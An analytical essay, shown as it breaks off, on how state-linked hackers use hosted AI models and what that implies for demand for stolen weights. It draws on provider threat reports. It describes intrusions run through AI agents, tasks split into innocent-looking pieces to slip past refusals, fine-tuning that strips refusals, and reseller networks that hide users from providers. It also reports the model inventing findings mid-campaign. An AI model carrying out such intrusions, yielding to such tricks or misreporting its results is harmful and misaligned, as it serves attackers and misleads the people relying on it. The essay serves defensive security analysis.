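# What state hackers' use of commercial AI models implies about demand for stolen model weights

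## Hosted models, model weights and three kinds of demand

Commercial AI models such as OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude run in data centres that their makers own or rent, and customers use them over the internet. Some of those customers are hackers who work for governments, and since 2024 OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic have published reports about finding them on their services. At first the hackers used the models for research and help with scripts; later they had the models carry out much of an intrusion. Security specialists also worry that the same governments might break into an AI company and copy a model. Hackers' use of commercial models could imply either less or more demand for stolen ones, because a state that can rent a model for the price of a subscription may see no reason to steal it, or may learn from using it how much a copy would be worth.

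A thief would take the model's weights. A language model is a very large network of simple calculating units, and each weight is a number that sets how strongly one unit acts on another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes training as repeatedly adjusting those numbers against examples. Nearly all the cost of making a model goes into producing its weights. RAND (2024), a US research institute that studied how to protect weights, cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. The weights are stored as a set of files some terabytes in size. To use them, a thief needs computers to run them on and a description of the model's architecture (how the units fit together), though RAND thought a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

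A hosted model stays on its provider's computers. The user has an account and sends prompts through a website, an app or an API, which lets other software send prompts to the model. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, as Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba have done. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, but a thief who obtained them could run a copy. In daily use, that copy should behave much like a downloaded open-weight model, so experience with open-weight models is a fair guide to what a thief would gain.

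### An account compared with a copy

First, the provider of a hosted model can log each request, scan it and tie it to an account. People who run a model on their own machines keep their data off other people's servers, which Bengio and colleagues list among the legitimate benefits of open weights. A spy agency has more reason than most users to want this privacy, because its prompts may name a target or contain stolen documents.

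Some users reach hosted models through reseller networks, which pool accounts or keys and sell access, often to people in countries that the provider bars. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a China-linked group, UNC5673, that used account-pooling tools of this kind. Pooling hides the user's identity from the provider, but the provider still receives the prompts, and the reseller can read them too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a fraudulent reseller whose customers thought they were buying cheap access to Claude. The operators sent their traffic to a different model and stole their credentials.

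The power to refuse or ban depends partly on the service around the model and partly on the weights. Misuse detectors, identity checks and bans belong to the service, so they don't apply to a thief who runs the weights elsewhere. Refusals are trained into the model, so stolen weights still contain them. However, *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for research on securing AI, says that a relatively small amount of retraining can remove refusals and leave the model's abilities intact. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reports a trial in which two models whose refusals had been deliberately removed complied with 89 and 100 percent of harmful requests. The same article cautions that removal is uncertain on the largest models and often makes them worse, so a thief could probably, but not certainly, turn a stolen frontier model into an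 unrestricted one of the same quality.

A provider can also decide who gets access to a model. A restricted model is a hosted model that the provider offers only to approved users because of its abilities. In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to the US Congress on behalf of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, Meserole (2026) points to programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI that give trusted defenders advanced hacking skills. A company can also withdraw access to a closed model if a government judges it a security concern, and *Guardrails Under Test* gives Anthropic's Fable 5 as an example. Hackers in Moscow or Beijing could therefore lose access because of an adversary government's decision.

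Customers can retrain some hosted models without holding a copy of the weights. Some providers sell fine-tuning, which is further training on examples the customer chooses, and Bengio and colleagues list GPT-5 among the models that customers could adapt this way. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that researchers have used such a service to remove a closed model's protections, and that the same removal is far cheaper, and irreversible, once the weights are public. A fine-tuning customer never receives the altered weights, and the provider can delete them. Someone with a copy of the weights could train the model on a private collection of malware, or on notes about one target's network, without showing the material to anyone.

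Hardware is one reason to prefer an account with a provider to a copy of the weights. The provider buys the chips, pays for the electricity and spreads the cost over all its customers. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). Anyone with a copy of the weights has to find the hardware to run it. *Guardrails Under Test* gives the example of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, which is too large to run on any computer an individual has at home. The article treats this as a logistical problem that disappears once somebody with the means decides to run the model. That is true of a rich state, but less obviously true of one that is short of chips.

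Account holders get each new version of a hosted model on the day of release, along with any new restrictions, because the host can push a fix to every user at once. The developer cannot patch a stolen copy, but the thief doesn't get the developer's improvements either. Early in 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones, so a thief could expect an advantage to last for months before an equally capable model was free to download.

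### How a provider comes to see a state-linked group

State hackers do not identify themselves when they sign up for a commercial AI model, so the public learns about them mostly from provider reports, in which a company's investigators describe misuse they found on its own service. In these reports, a state-linked group is a set of hackers whom investigators connect to a government. Its members may be employees, contractors or allies whom the government merely tolerates.

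Part of the evidence is account data. In OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026), the company judged that a cluster of accounts likely originated in China; the users wrote in Simplified Chinese and connected through VPNs, which mask a user's location. (They were making political cartoons and comments, not hacking, but investigators look at the same signals in both cases.) Prompts can reveal more. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users who asked ChatGPT to polish their internal work reports, which showed the company how they thought about keeping their operation secure. The pace of requests is also evidence. The hackers in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) sent thousands of requests, several per second at the peak, faster than any person could type.

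The rest comes from outside. Google's analysts combine what they see on Gemini with the findings of Mandiant, the company's incident-response arm, which investigates break-ins on victims' systems. Meserole told Congress that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) share threat information. Companies sometimes also receive tips. Anthropic first found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after hearing from researchers who track the Wagner mercenary group.

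Attribution is the judgement that a particular group, with a particular government behind it, carried out an operation. The evidence for it varies in strength. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a set of apparently fraudulent job applicants whose location and nationality the company could not determine. OpenAI could say only that their behaviour matched schemes others had already tied to North Korea. Anthropic had stronger evidence about a group it tracks as GTG-20006. One operator spoke Russian, the methods and targets (mainly Ukrainian and European government bodies) fitted Russian espionage, and the evidence was consistent with public reporting on a known group, Midnight Blizzard.

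Some cases don't fit these categories well. One is GTG-10007, an espionage operation that Anthropic also describes, whose Chinese-speaking operators probably lived in Changsha. Two of them were undergraduates, and one was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. They gathered material that matched state intelligence priorities, but Anthropic does not name an agency that employed them, and there may not have been one.

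The accused dispute these claims. After Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group for the 2025 campaign, China's foreign ministry said the company had made accusations without evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*. The Express Tribune reported that several analysts noted the company had not released the technical details outsiders would need to check its account. A provider also sees only the part of an operation that runs on its own models, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that one operation may use several models.

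### Assistance, independence and the weights

The claim that state hackers want frontier AI can mean three things, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence of another. Hackers may want AI help with hacking (demand for assistance), AI help that no outsider can watch, refuse or cut off (demand for independence), or the weights of a particular closed model (demand for the weights).

The 2025 campaign is a clear case of hackers getting a model's assistance without independence from the company that supplied it. The group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, targeted roughly 30 organisations through Claude accounts, and the model did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. It detected the operation in mid-September 2025, spent ten days mapping it, banned accounts as it found them, and alerted victims and the authorities.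 The episode doesn't show whether the hackers wanted independence. They may have wanted it but had no better option, or they may have expected to lose little beyond the accounts if they were exposed.

A hacking unit can become independent of AI providers without stealing weights. For example, it could download Kimi K3, a large model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, and run it on its own servers, where no provider could see its prompts or cut off its access. The unit would then have a reason to want Claude's weights only if Claude were enough better to justify a difficult break-in.

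Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, is a second way to do this. It copies some of the abilities without taking the weights, and Meserole notes that it does not copy the safeguards. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) accuses six Chinese firms of distilling American models through millions of exchanges, likely with their government's awareness. A hacking unit could use the models these firms build, though the firms are not hacking units themselves.

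An attacker can want a particular model without wanting its weights. A Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-50020 attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, with the stated aim of getting access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Every attempt failed. A working key to the hosted model would have met that aim.

The demands may also come from different institutions in the same state. *AI Security Priorities* lists, as one danger of theft, that a rival state could erase years of technological advantage. That is a motive for an industrial ministry or a national AI laboratory. A state's hackers could be content with their accounts while its AI industry badly wants the weights. The hackers would still be the ones ordered to steal them, and no one could have predicted that order from their earlier use of ChatGPT or Claude.

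### Why the answer matters, and how to put the question

AI developers decide how strongly to guard model weights partly by judging who would try to steal them. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and set a security level to match each. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a Financial Times story that puts both companies at or just below the third level, which is enough against criminal gangs but not against skilled government hackers. How alarming that is depends on how much states want the weights. RAND observes that even the most advanced states rarely mount their most heavily resourced operations, so an operation of that kind against an AI company has to compete with their other targets. Developers who overestimate the demand spend heavily and slow down their own researchers for little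 gain, while those who underestimate it risk a loss they cannot reverse, since nobody can recall stolen weights.

One way to test which kind of demand a state has is to ask how it would respond if it suddenly lost hosted access. If its hackers had been using accounts as a substitute for a stolen copy, the state would try harder to steal weights. If the accounts had increased its interest in weights by regularly showing operators what the newest models can do, it would eventually try less hard. That decline would be slow because operators would remember what they had been using, and for the first few months the loss of their tools might push them towards theft anyway. If any competent model would do, the hackers would download one, and attempts to steal weights from AI companies would hardly change.

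No one will run that experiment in full, but providers run a small part of it whenever they ban a group, block a country or withdraw a model. What the users do next is evidence of which kind of demand they had.

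## What state hackers have done with commercial models

The public record starts on 14 February 2024, when Microsoft and OpenAI named five state-linked groups that had been using OpenAI's models. Microsoft was already tracking the servers and accounts that these groups used for hacking. According to Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), the company's analysts collected data on activity from that infrastructure and passed it to OpenAI, which could then look for the same users among its customers.

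### Research, translation and scripts

The five groups came from four countries and mostly asked for the kind of help an office worker might want.

| Group | Government link, according to Microsoft | What its members asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard | Russia (military intelligence, GRU Unit 26165) | How satellite communication and radar imaging work; help with simple scripts |
| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Names of experts and think tanks that study North Korea; explanations of published software flaws; text for phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or opening malware) |
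| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran (Revolutionary Guard) | Phishing emails, one of them aimed at prominent feminists; web code; ways for malware to escape notice |
| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Background on companies and hacking tools; scripts; translations |
| Salmon Typhoon | China | Translations of technical papers; facts about intelligence agencies and well-known people; corrections to code |

Microsoft compared Salmon Typhoon's questions to the use of a search engine. When the group's members asked for code that looked malicious, the model declined. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI found a significant attack that relied on the models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) repeated the company's earlier assessment that GPT-4 added little to what hackers could already do with public, non-AI tools. OpenAI closed the accounts, which the hackers could easily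 give up.

The groups showed mild demand for assistance, since they were mostly trying out a new tool on small jobs. Forest Blizzard's questions also provide a little evidence about demand for independence. This Russian military intelligence unit sent an American company questions about radar and satellites, possibly connected with the war in Ukraine, so its members either didn't expect anyone to read them or didn't much care. Microsoft presented the five groups as a sample when it was tracking about 160 state groups, so the disclosure doesn't show how many others were doing the same.

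### Old methods, done faster

By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks of hackers, scammers and propagandists. It repeatedly found that they were adding AI to their existing routines rather than designing new ones around it. Two clusters of hackers in its October 2025 report have probable but unproven ties to states.

The members of one cluster wrote in Chinese, and their targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry and American universities and think tanks. They asked ChatGPT for short, polite emails from invented academics or conference organisers, then asked it to adjust the tone or replace a word with the local usage, but they left implausible contact details in the signatures. They discussed in detail how to encrypt their malware's traffic, but then protected it with a simple fixed key. They also asked ChatGPT how to automate more of the work with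 DeepSeek, a Chinese model, though OpenAI could not tell whether they did so.

The other cluster worked in Korean. Many of its accounts were active during the same short periods, and each handled one task, such as converting browser extensions or setting up a server. The activity overlapped with a campaign, described by the security company Trellix, against South Korean diplomatic missions. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had produced the malware in that campaign, and it did not attribute the activity to North Korea.

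Because the models refused openly malicious requests, both clusters asked mainly for pieces of code or text that looked innocent on their own. OpenAI concluded that neither had gained an ability it could not have found elsewhere. They wanted help that saved time, and a somewhat weaker model would probably have saved them nearly as much. Nothing in either case suggests that they were interested in GPT's weights.

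A month later Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that hackers had gone beyond using AI for productivity and were deploying malware that calls on an AI model while it runs. One of the groups was APT28, which overlaps with the group Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard, named in the 2024 disclosure. (Security companies often have different names for the same hackers, and APT, for advanced persistent threat, is a common label for state-linked groups.) According to iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says*, APT28 used malware called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukrainian targets. PROMPTSTEAL uses a language model to write its commands as it runs, whereas ordinary malware carries them with it. It then uses the commands to collect documents and details of the victim's computer. Google did not confirm that this worked reliably. The model was Qwen, an open-weight model from China,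 which the malware reached through another company's hosting service. APT28 could have run Qwen on its own servers but evidently did not think it worthwhile, at least for this program, so even here the demand was for assistance.

Most of the other groups in Google's November 2025 report simply had Gemini accounts. A suspected Chinese hacker consulted it at nearly every stage of an attack, and asked most about systems that seemed unfamiliar to them, such as cloud infrastructure. The hacker already had stolen credentials for a victim's cloud servers and wanted to know how to use them. APT41, a Chinese group, got help with code for controlling infected machines. A North Korean group used Gemini to write excuses in Spanish for rescheduling meetings.

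Members of MUDDYCOAST, an Iranian group, posed as students and asked Gemini to help with a script that contained the addresses of their control servers and the encryption keys. Google used this information to disrupt the group's wider campaign. If the group had run a model on its own machines, Google would not have seen the script. MUDDYCOAST therefore had a strong reason to want independence from commercial providers afterwards, but its behaviour up to then showed only demand for assistance. iTnews also pointed out that Google disabled accounts after detecting misuse instead of blocking it as it happened. Hackers could get some use out of an account before losing it, which may be why so many tolerated being watched.

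In February 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group could connect more of what hackers typed into Gemini with what they went on to do. Temp.HEX, a Chinese group, compiled information on individuals in Pakistan and soon afterwards included similar targets in a campaign. The Iranian group APT42 gave Gemini the biography of a target and asked for a persona that the person would be likely to answer. UNC2970, a North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters, looked up technical jobs and salaries at defence and security companies. (Google uses UNC, for uncategorised, for a cluster of activity that it has not yet merged into a named group.)

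Some Chinese groups were relying on the model more heavily. APT31 had Gemini analyse possible ways into particular American targets and plan how to test them. UNC795 used Gemini several days a week in most weeks to troubleshoot code and do research for its intrusions, and tried to build an AI tool to audit software. Gemini refused the requests that broke Google's rules. Because UNC795 used Gemini so regularly, losing the account would have set it back more than it did the groups of 2024. Google still judged that no state group had achieved a breakthrough.

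The same report contains the most direct observation published by then about the third kind of demand. Through 2025, Google did not see any state group it tracks directly attack a frontier model. The attempts it saw to copy Gemini came from private companies and researchers, who used distillation. This is only modest evidence against strong demand for the weights that year, because a state that wanted to steal a model would try to hide the theft from Google.

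### Hunting for flaws and building infrastructure

Google's May 2026 report describes groups that gave models larger technical tasks. APT45, a North Korean group, sent Gemini thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse catalogued software flaws one after another and check whether sample exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) worked. Google Threat Intelligence Group thought this would give APT45 a larger stock of working exploits than it could practically manage without AI.

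The flaws were already public, and software makers usually issue fixes for known flaws, so the exploits are useful mainly against victims who have not installed the fixes. APT45 needed a large amount of competent, routine work, which does not obviously require the best model. But the volume gives APT45 a reason to want independence from commercial providers, because a provider can spot a pattern in thousands of near-identical prompts.

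UNC2814, a suspected Chinese group, gave Gemini a harder task. It told the model to act as an expert in the security of embedded devices and look for flaws in firmware, the software built into hardware, from the router maker TP-Link, and in programs that use OFTP, a protocol companies use to exchange files. Finding a new flaw in a router is more valuable to a spy than confirming an old one, and a better model should find more of them, so UNC2814 had at least as much reason as any other user in Google's report to care which model it used. However, Google does not describe the group trying to get Gemini except through its account, so this case is still only evidence of hackers using a model for assistance.

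Hackers in this period also found a way to adapt models without changing their weights. Google saw some of them experimenting with an add-on for Anthropic's Claude Code, built from a collection of more than 85,000 real security flaws that the Chinese website WooYun had gathered between 2010 and 2016. A model given these cases analyzes new code more like an experienced reviewer would. An add-on like this gives an account holder, almost for free, part of what a thief would gain by retraining a stolen copy of the model.

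APT27, also Chinese, used Gemini to speed up work on an application for managing a relay network. Hackers pass their traffic through a chain of relays to hide where an attack comes from. Google inferred the application's purpose from its code. The application sent traffic through three relays, whereas a privacy service normally uses one, and it listed home routers and mobile wifi devices as equipment it could manage, probably so that the traffic would seem to come from ordinary households. APT27 used Gemini as a programming assistant, and the finished application did not need it, so a ban would not have taken the relay network down.

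The hackers behind the Russian-linked malware in the report seem to have needed even less from a model. They were attacking Ukrainian organisations and had a model write large amounts of useless code to hide the harmful part. One of the programs checks the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times, and almost any model can write padding like that.

In one case in Google's May report, a suspected Chinese hacker used two agent systems against a Japanese technology company and a cybersecurity platform in East Asia. An agent is a model connected to tools, which carries out a series of steps and chooses each one based on the last. One system kept a running record of information about the target's systems and used it to switch between scanning tools. The other tested whether apparent weaknesses were real. The hacker wanted the model to do more than advise, but still only to assist. The software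 around the model was free for anyone to download.

### GTG-1002 and the first campaign run by agents

By then Anthropic had reported the September 2025 campaign in which GTG-1002 used Claude to do most of the hacking (GTG stands for generative threat group, Anthropic's label for people who misuse AI). The 30 or so targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

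Anthropic found that the group had written a framework around Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run software. After a human operator entered a target, the framework divided the attack into small technical jobs and gave them to several instances of Claude, which worked in parallel. Each job looked like routine security testing on its own, and the operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms. The framework tracked the results and selected the next stage. Claude could resume a campaign after several days without anyone re-explaining the situation.

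Most of the programs that Claude used were free security tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. Very little of the malware was new. The group had put its effort into connecting the tools to the model through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to other software.

People stepped in at a few points to choose targets, approve the move from looking around a network to attacking it, authorise the use of stolen passwords to go further into a victim's systems, and make the final decision about which data to take. In one example from Anthropic, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw, writing an exploit and exploring the systems behind it, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reading the findings and giving approval. In a second example, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent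 five to twenty minutes.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, based on the speed and volume of requests and on patterns of activity. This estimate measures effort, not the share of a spy agency's skill that a model can replace, because the remaining 10 to 20 percent included the decisions on which the whole operation depended.

Claude also made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery, so the operators had to check all its findings. Anthropic regarded this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, and it may partly explain why attacks on some 30 targets led to only a handful of confirmed break-ins. After some of those break-ins, the group seems to have handed its access to other teams for longer-term spying, which suggests a larger organisation behind it. Anthropic calls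 the group Chinese and state-sponsored. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a public catalogue of hacking techniques, describes it a little more cautiously as having a likely link to China.

GTG-1002 plainly wanted assistance, and the details of its campaign offer a little evidence about the other two kinds of demand. The group had Claude read stolen databases and sort them by intelligence value, which exposed its victims and the stolen data to an American company. If the group wanted independence, it did not want it enough to keep even this work on its own model. As for the weights, the campaign is hard to read as evidence that the group needed Claude in particular. The custom part of the operation was the framework, which was built on an open standard and should work with other capable models after some adjustment. Anthropic itself thought the case probably reflected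 what hackers could do with other leading models too.

### GTG-20006 and malware that agents rebuild

The Russian espionage group GTG-20006 used Claude for more of its daily work. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that the group had attacked, scouted or included in its plans. The organisations included ministries, embassies, think tanks and arms companies, and most were in Ukraine or elsewhere in Europe.

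Once a security company recognises a piece of malware, it normally sends its customers a signature that lets their computers block it, and the hackers have to write something new. GTG-20006 automated this work. Agents checked whether security products could detect the group's malware, then altered, rebuilt and retested any detected program until no product flagged it. The new version then went to the servers from which victims would download it. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, at least in theory, get around new detections faster than defenders produce them.

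Other automated routines registered web addresses, set up the servers that sent phishing emails, and watched for victims who fell for them. Scheduled jobs renewed stolen access tokens with nobody present. The operators spent most of their time refining the written instructions that guided these routines, although a person still chose each target.

The group took hundreds of gigabytes of data. It copied mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. It also broke into at least three hotel wifi providers to reach particular guests.

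The group also prioritized drones. It stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering it, learning about the parts, the suppliers and a product that the maker had not announced. Anthropic noted the group's particular interest in AI-related vision firmware. A Russian espionage group was therefore ready to steal AI technology when it had a military use. This is quite different from stealing a frontier language model, and the kinds of target that Anthropic lists for the group do not include AI developers. Still, GTG-20006 was skilled at stealing technology and did so habitually, and someone could have directed it to target a different company.

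GTG-20006's use of Claude shows demand for assistance at every stage of an operation. It also gives the group a stronger reason to want independence from commercial providers than any of the groups that asked for scripts or translations. APT27's relay software would keep running after a ban, but malware that agents must rebuild starts to become outdated as soon as the agents stop. Closing the accounts therefore damages the current operation as well as slowing preparation for the next one. Even so, the group had built its routines on a service that Anthropic could and did cut off.

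### GTG-10007 and the search for unknown flaws

The third group, GTG-10007, used Claude to look for unreported software flaws, called zero-days because the software's maker has had no time to fix them. They are among the most valuable things a hacking unit can have, and finding them has traditionally taken scarce experts a long time.

Anthropic describes agents that searched around the clock for flaws in security products and network equipment. They took apart the software inside these products, proposed where flaws might be, and wrote code to test each idea on copies in the group's own laboratory. They revised the code until it worked or the idea failed, and stored what they had learned for the next attempt. One such search, aimed at network equipment, produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Another, aimed at a major intrusion-detection product, found several unknown flaws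 that the group confirmed in its laboratory. Meanwhile, the group was trying to break into the same kinds of equipment at government organisations in several countries.

This is a considerable advance on APT45, which had a model work through flaws already in a public catalogue. But the group had not confirmed all of the dozen possible flaws, and the false discoveries in the GTG-1002 campaign are a reason to expect that some were not real.

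GTG-10007 targeted about fifty organisations. It took hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education company and got into a retailer's live systems, where it showed it could make changes. It also retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. The group ran thirteen agents on a schedule to collect public material such as American military websites and contract notices. Another program scored and summarised their findings in the style of intelligence reports and sent the results to a portal for readers.

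Those reports were presumably meant for someone, but Anthropic does not say who. This is the Changsha group, whose link to the Chinese state is unclear. Two of its members were undergraduates, and one member had been an intern at the Chinese security company Sangfor. Anthropic adds that the group's hands-on, rather than automated, efforts were all directed at victims inside China, which is strange for a foreign intelligence operation. The members may have been contractors, recruits in training, or ambitious students who hoped to sell what they found.

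The group clearly wanted a lot of help, but its willingness to rely on an outside provider is more surprising. An unknown flaw loses most of its value once the maker learns of it, and GTG-10007 was building its collection of flaws on a service whose provider could read every step. If a state agency was directing the work, it accepted a serious risk to its secrets in exchange for a better model. If the operators were students working for themselves, they may have lacked the hardware and money for anything else, and the case is weak evidence of what the Chinese state wants. Neither explanation involves an attempt to obtain Claude's weights.

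In all three campaigns, people remained in charge of choosing victims and reviewing results. Anthropic also cautions against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, because a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins in its September 2026 report.

Google saw hackers' use of agents spread during 2026. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley's AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off for Cybercriminals* says Google's September report described hackers, many of them with direct ties to America's adversaries, moving from chatbots to agents. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes an incident in which attackers used agents to take over a cloud resource and then to plan, build and run a mass theft of passwords, all in less than six hours. Townsend's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) highlighted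 the gains for attackers with fewer resources. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote of hackers deploying frameworks in which several agents work together. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) cited the shift to autonomous attacks as a reason to buy automated defences.

John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's group, told readers in September to assume that every hacking group now uses AI in some capacity. If he is right, demand for AI assistance is universal among hacking groups and can't help identify the states that might steal a model, since states with no such plans use AI too.

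### The 832 banned accounts

Companies choose striking cases for their reports, and Anthropic says its September 2026 cases are not typical. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a broader view, covering 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The accounts belonged to criminals and other hackers as well as state-linked groups, and the study does not report results for states separately. The accounts are also not a random sample, because the researchers kept only the banned accounts with enough detail to classify.

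For each account, they summarized what the user had done and matched the hacking techniques to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of them. This gave 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the harm that had followed or could follow. Because they added the points rather than multiplying them, a user who built dangerous malware but had no known victim still gets a substantial score. The score therefore ranks cases by how much they should worry defenders and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

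The users most often used Claude to prepare for attacks. About 69 percent had it help them develop tools for attacks, and nearly all of those were writing malware. Only 54 of the 832 users, or 6.5 percent, used it for lateral movement, which is moving from one computer to the next inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 percent in the first six months of the year to 56.1 percent in the second. Instances of tool development fell by 12 percent, while searches for user accounts inside a network rose by 8.9 percent and automated removal of data by 6.2 percent. Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. The way they chose the sample could also have affected it, since accounts with a detailed history are easier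 to classify and perhaps more likely to look dangerous.

Technical skill was a poor guide to risk. Its correlation with the rest of the score was only 0.28, where 1 is a perfect match. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk users used at least that many, and several low-risk users used more. Guru and colleagues attribute GTG-1002's score to the framework that let Claude chain techniques and act on its own.

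Every user in the study was a customer of Anthropic, so it could hardly document anything but assistance from a commercial model. It shows hackers moving from having a model write malware to having it help them find a way through a victim's network. A hacker whose account is closed keeps any malware the model has already written, but one who needs the model to navigate a network loses its help in the middle of the job. As hackers make this shift, an account that the provider can close at any moment becomes less satisfactory, and independence from the provider is more valuable to them than it was in 2024.

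### The models on which Anthropic found no hacking

The malicious hacking that Anthropic found between December 2025 and August 2026 used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found none on Claude Fable or Claude Mythos, its much more capable lines, although an unauthorised distillation campaign, which was not hacking, did involve models of this class. Guru and colleagues describe Mythos Preview, an early version of Mythos, as approaching the best human researchers at finding and exploiting flaws, and Anthropic studied its offensive skills before offering it to the wider public.

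The Russian group that rebuilt its malware automatically and the operators in Changsha who collected zero-days both managed with models less capable than Anthropic's best. Ordinary models may therefore be good enough for state hackers, in which case few would go to the trouble of stealing a better one. UNC795's debugging and APT27's work on relay software fit this interpretation well.

Anthropic offers a different explanation, that the safeguards on Fable and Mythos greatly reduce the models' ability to carry out harmful hacking. If the safeguards kept hackers away, the result doesn't show how much they want to use these models, and a stolen copy would offer them something they cannot get from an account. At least one criminal, the attacker of AI companies known as GTG-50020, tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model.

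## The view that rented access makes theft unnecessary

The AI companies have described many operations by state hackers, and none of them was an attempt to steal a model's weights. The simplest explanation is that renting the model was enough.

It is hard to find anyone who argues outright that rented access makes theft unnecessary. Ord (2025) comes closest, arguing in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that stolen weights lose value as models depend more on the computing power they use while running. But Ord does not consider rented accounts as an alternative to theft. The full argument is an inference from Ord's point, the AI companies' findings about hackers, and research on the black market in accounts.

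On this view, a state that already has an account gains from theft only what the stolen copy offers beyond the account, so stealing is worthwhile if that extra value is greater than the cost of the theft. Suppose, with invented figures, that a copy would be worth $50 million to a hacking agency after running costs, and that accounts are worth $45 million after fees. The agency should spend no more than $5 million on stealing the copy. Without the accounts, it could justify spending up to $50 million.

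Hackers would gain little by stealing a model's weights instead of renting access if ordinary accounts give them the help they need, accounts are cheap and easy to replace after a ban, the provider takes care of hardware and upgrades, and theft is expensive and risky. Under these conditions, cheaper or more reliable access reduces the gain from theft further. A better model could raise or lower it. When Anthropic releases a better Claude, for example, both an account and a stolen copy become more valuable, and either could increase in value more than the other.

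### What hackers need from a model

After Anthropic exposed GTG-1002, the Chinese group that had Claude do most of the hacking in a 2025 campaign, some security researchers were unimpressed because the group had relied on free tools that defenders can easily detect. Uren (2025), in *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China*, answered that the campaign looked more like a research project on how to use AI for spying than a regular intelligence operation. The framework that directed the work was new, and the choice of model mattered less. Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told the news site CyberScoop that the framework was the hardest part of the system to build. Klein thought that one person using it could do the work of about ten.

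If the framework was the hardest part of the campaign, GTG-1002 would still have had to build it after stealing Claude's weights. By September 2026, the framework was no longer scarce either. Anthropic found that free attack software reproduced much of it, and that several of the operations it had investigated ran on such software. A hacker with a commercial AI account and a free framework already has most of what made the 2025 campaign remarkable.

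But a research project is an early stage, and a group that has finished experimenting may want something more dependable than an account that a company can close. Uren expects AI-run hacking to appeal first to states that attack many targets and can tolerate mistakes, and names China and North Korea. Those states can probably tolerate bans too, since a group collecting industrial secrets can move on to the next victim if it loses an account halfway through a break-in. Rented access is a poorer substitute for stolen weights when an agency has a single, heavily guarded target.

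### The market in accounts

China is a good test of whether accounts are easy to get, because Anthropic refuses to sell there. Anthropic said in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that it was tightening its rules partly because companies from barred countries kept getting access, for example through subsidiaries abroad. Even so, Osawa, in *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders*, describes Claude as quietly flourishing among Chinese businesses, including large technology companies.

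Many Chinese users buy from reseller networks, known locally as transfer stations. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) explains that the reseller runs a server outside China that forwards customers' requests to Anthropic under the reseller's own accounts and sends back the answers. Customers pay in yuan, usually one yuan for a dollar's worth of usage. Qian puts typical prices at 70 to 90 percent below the official ones.

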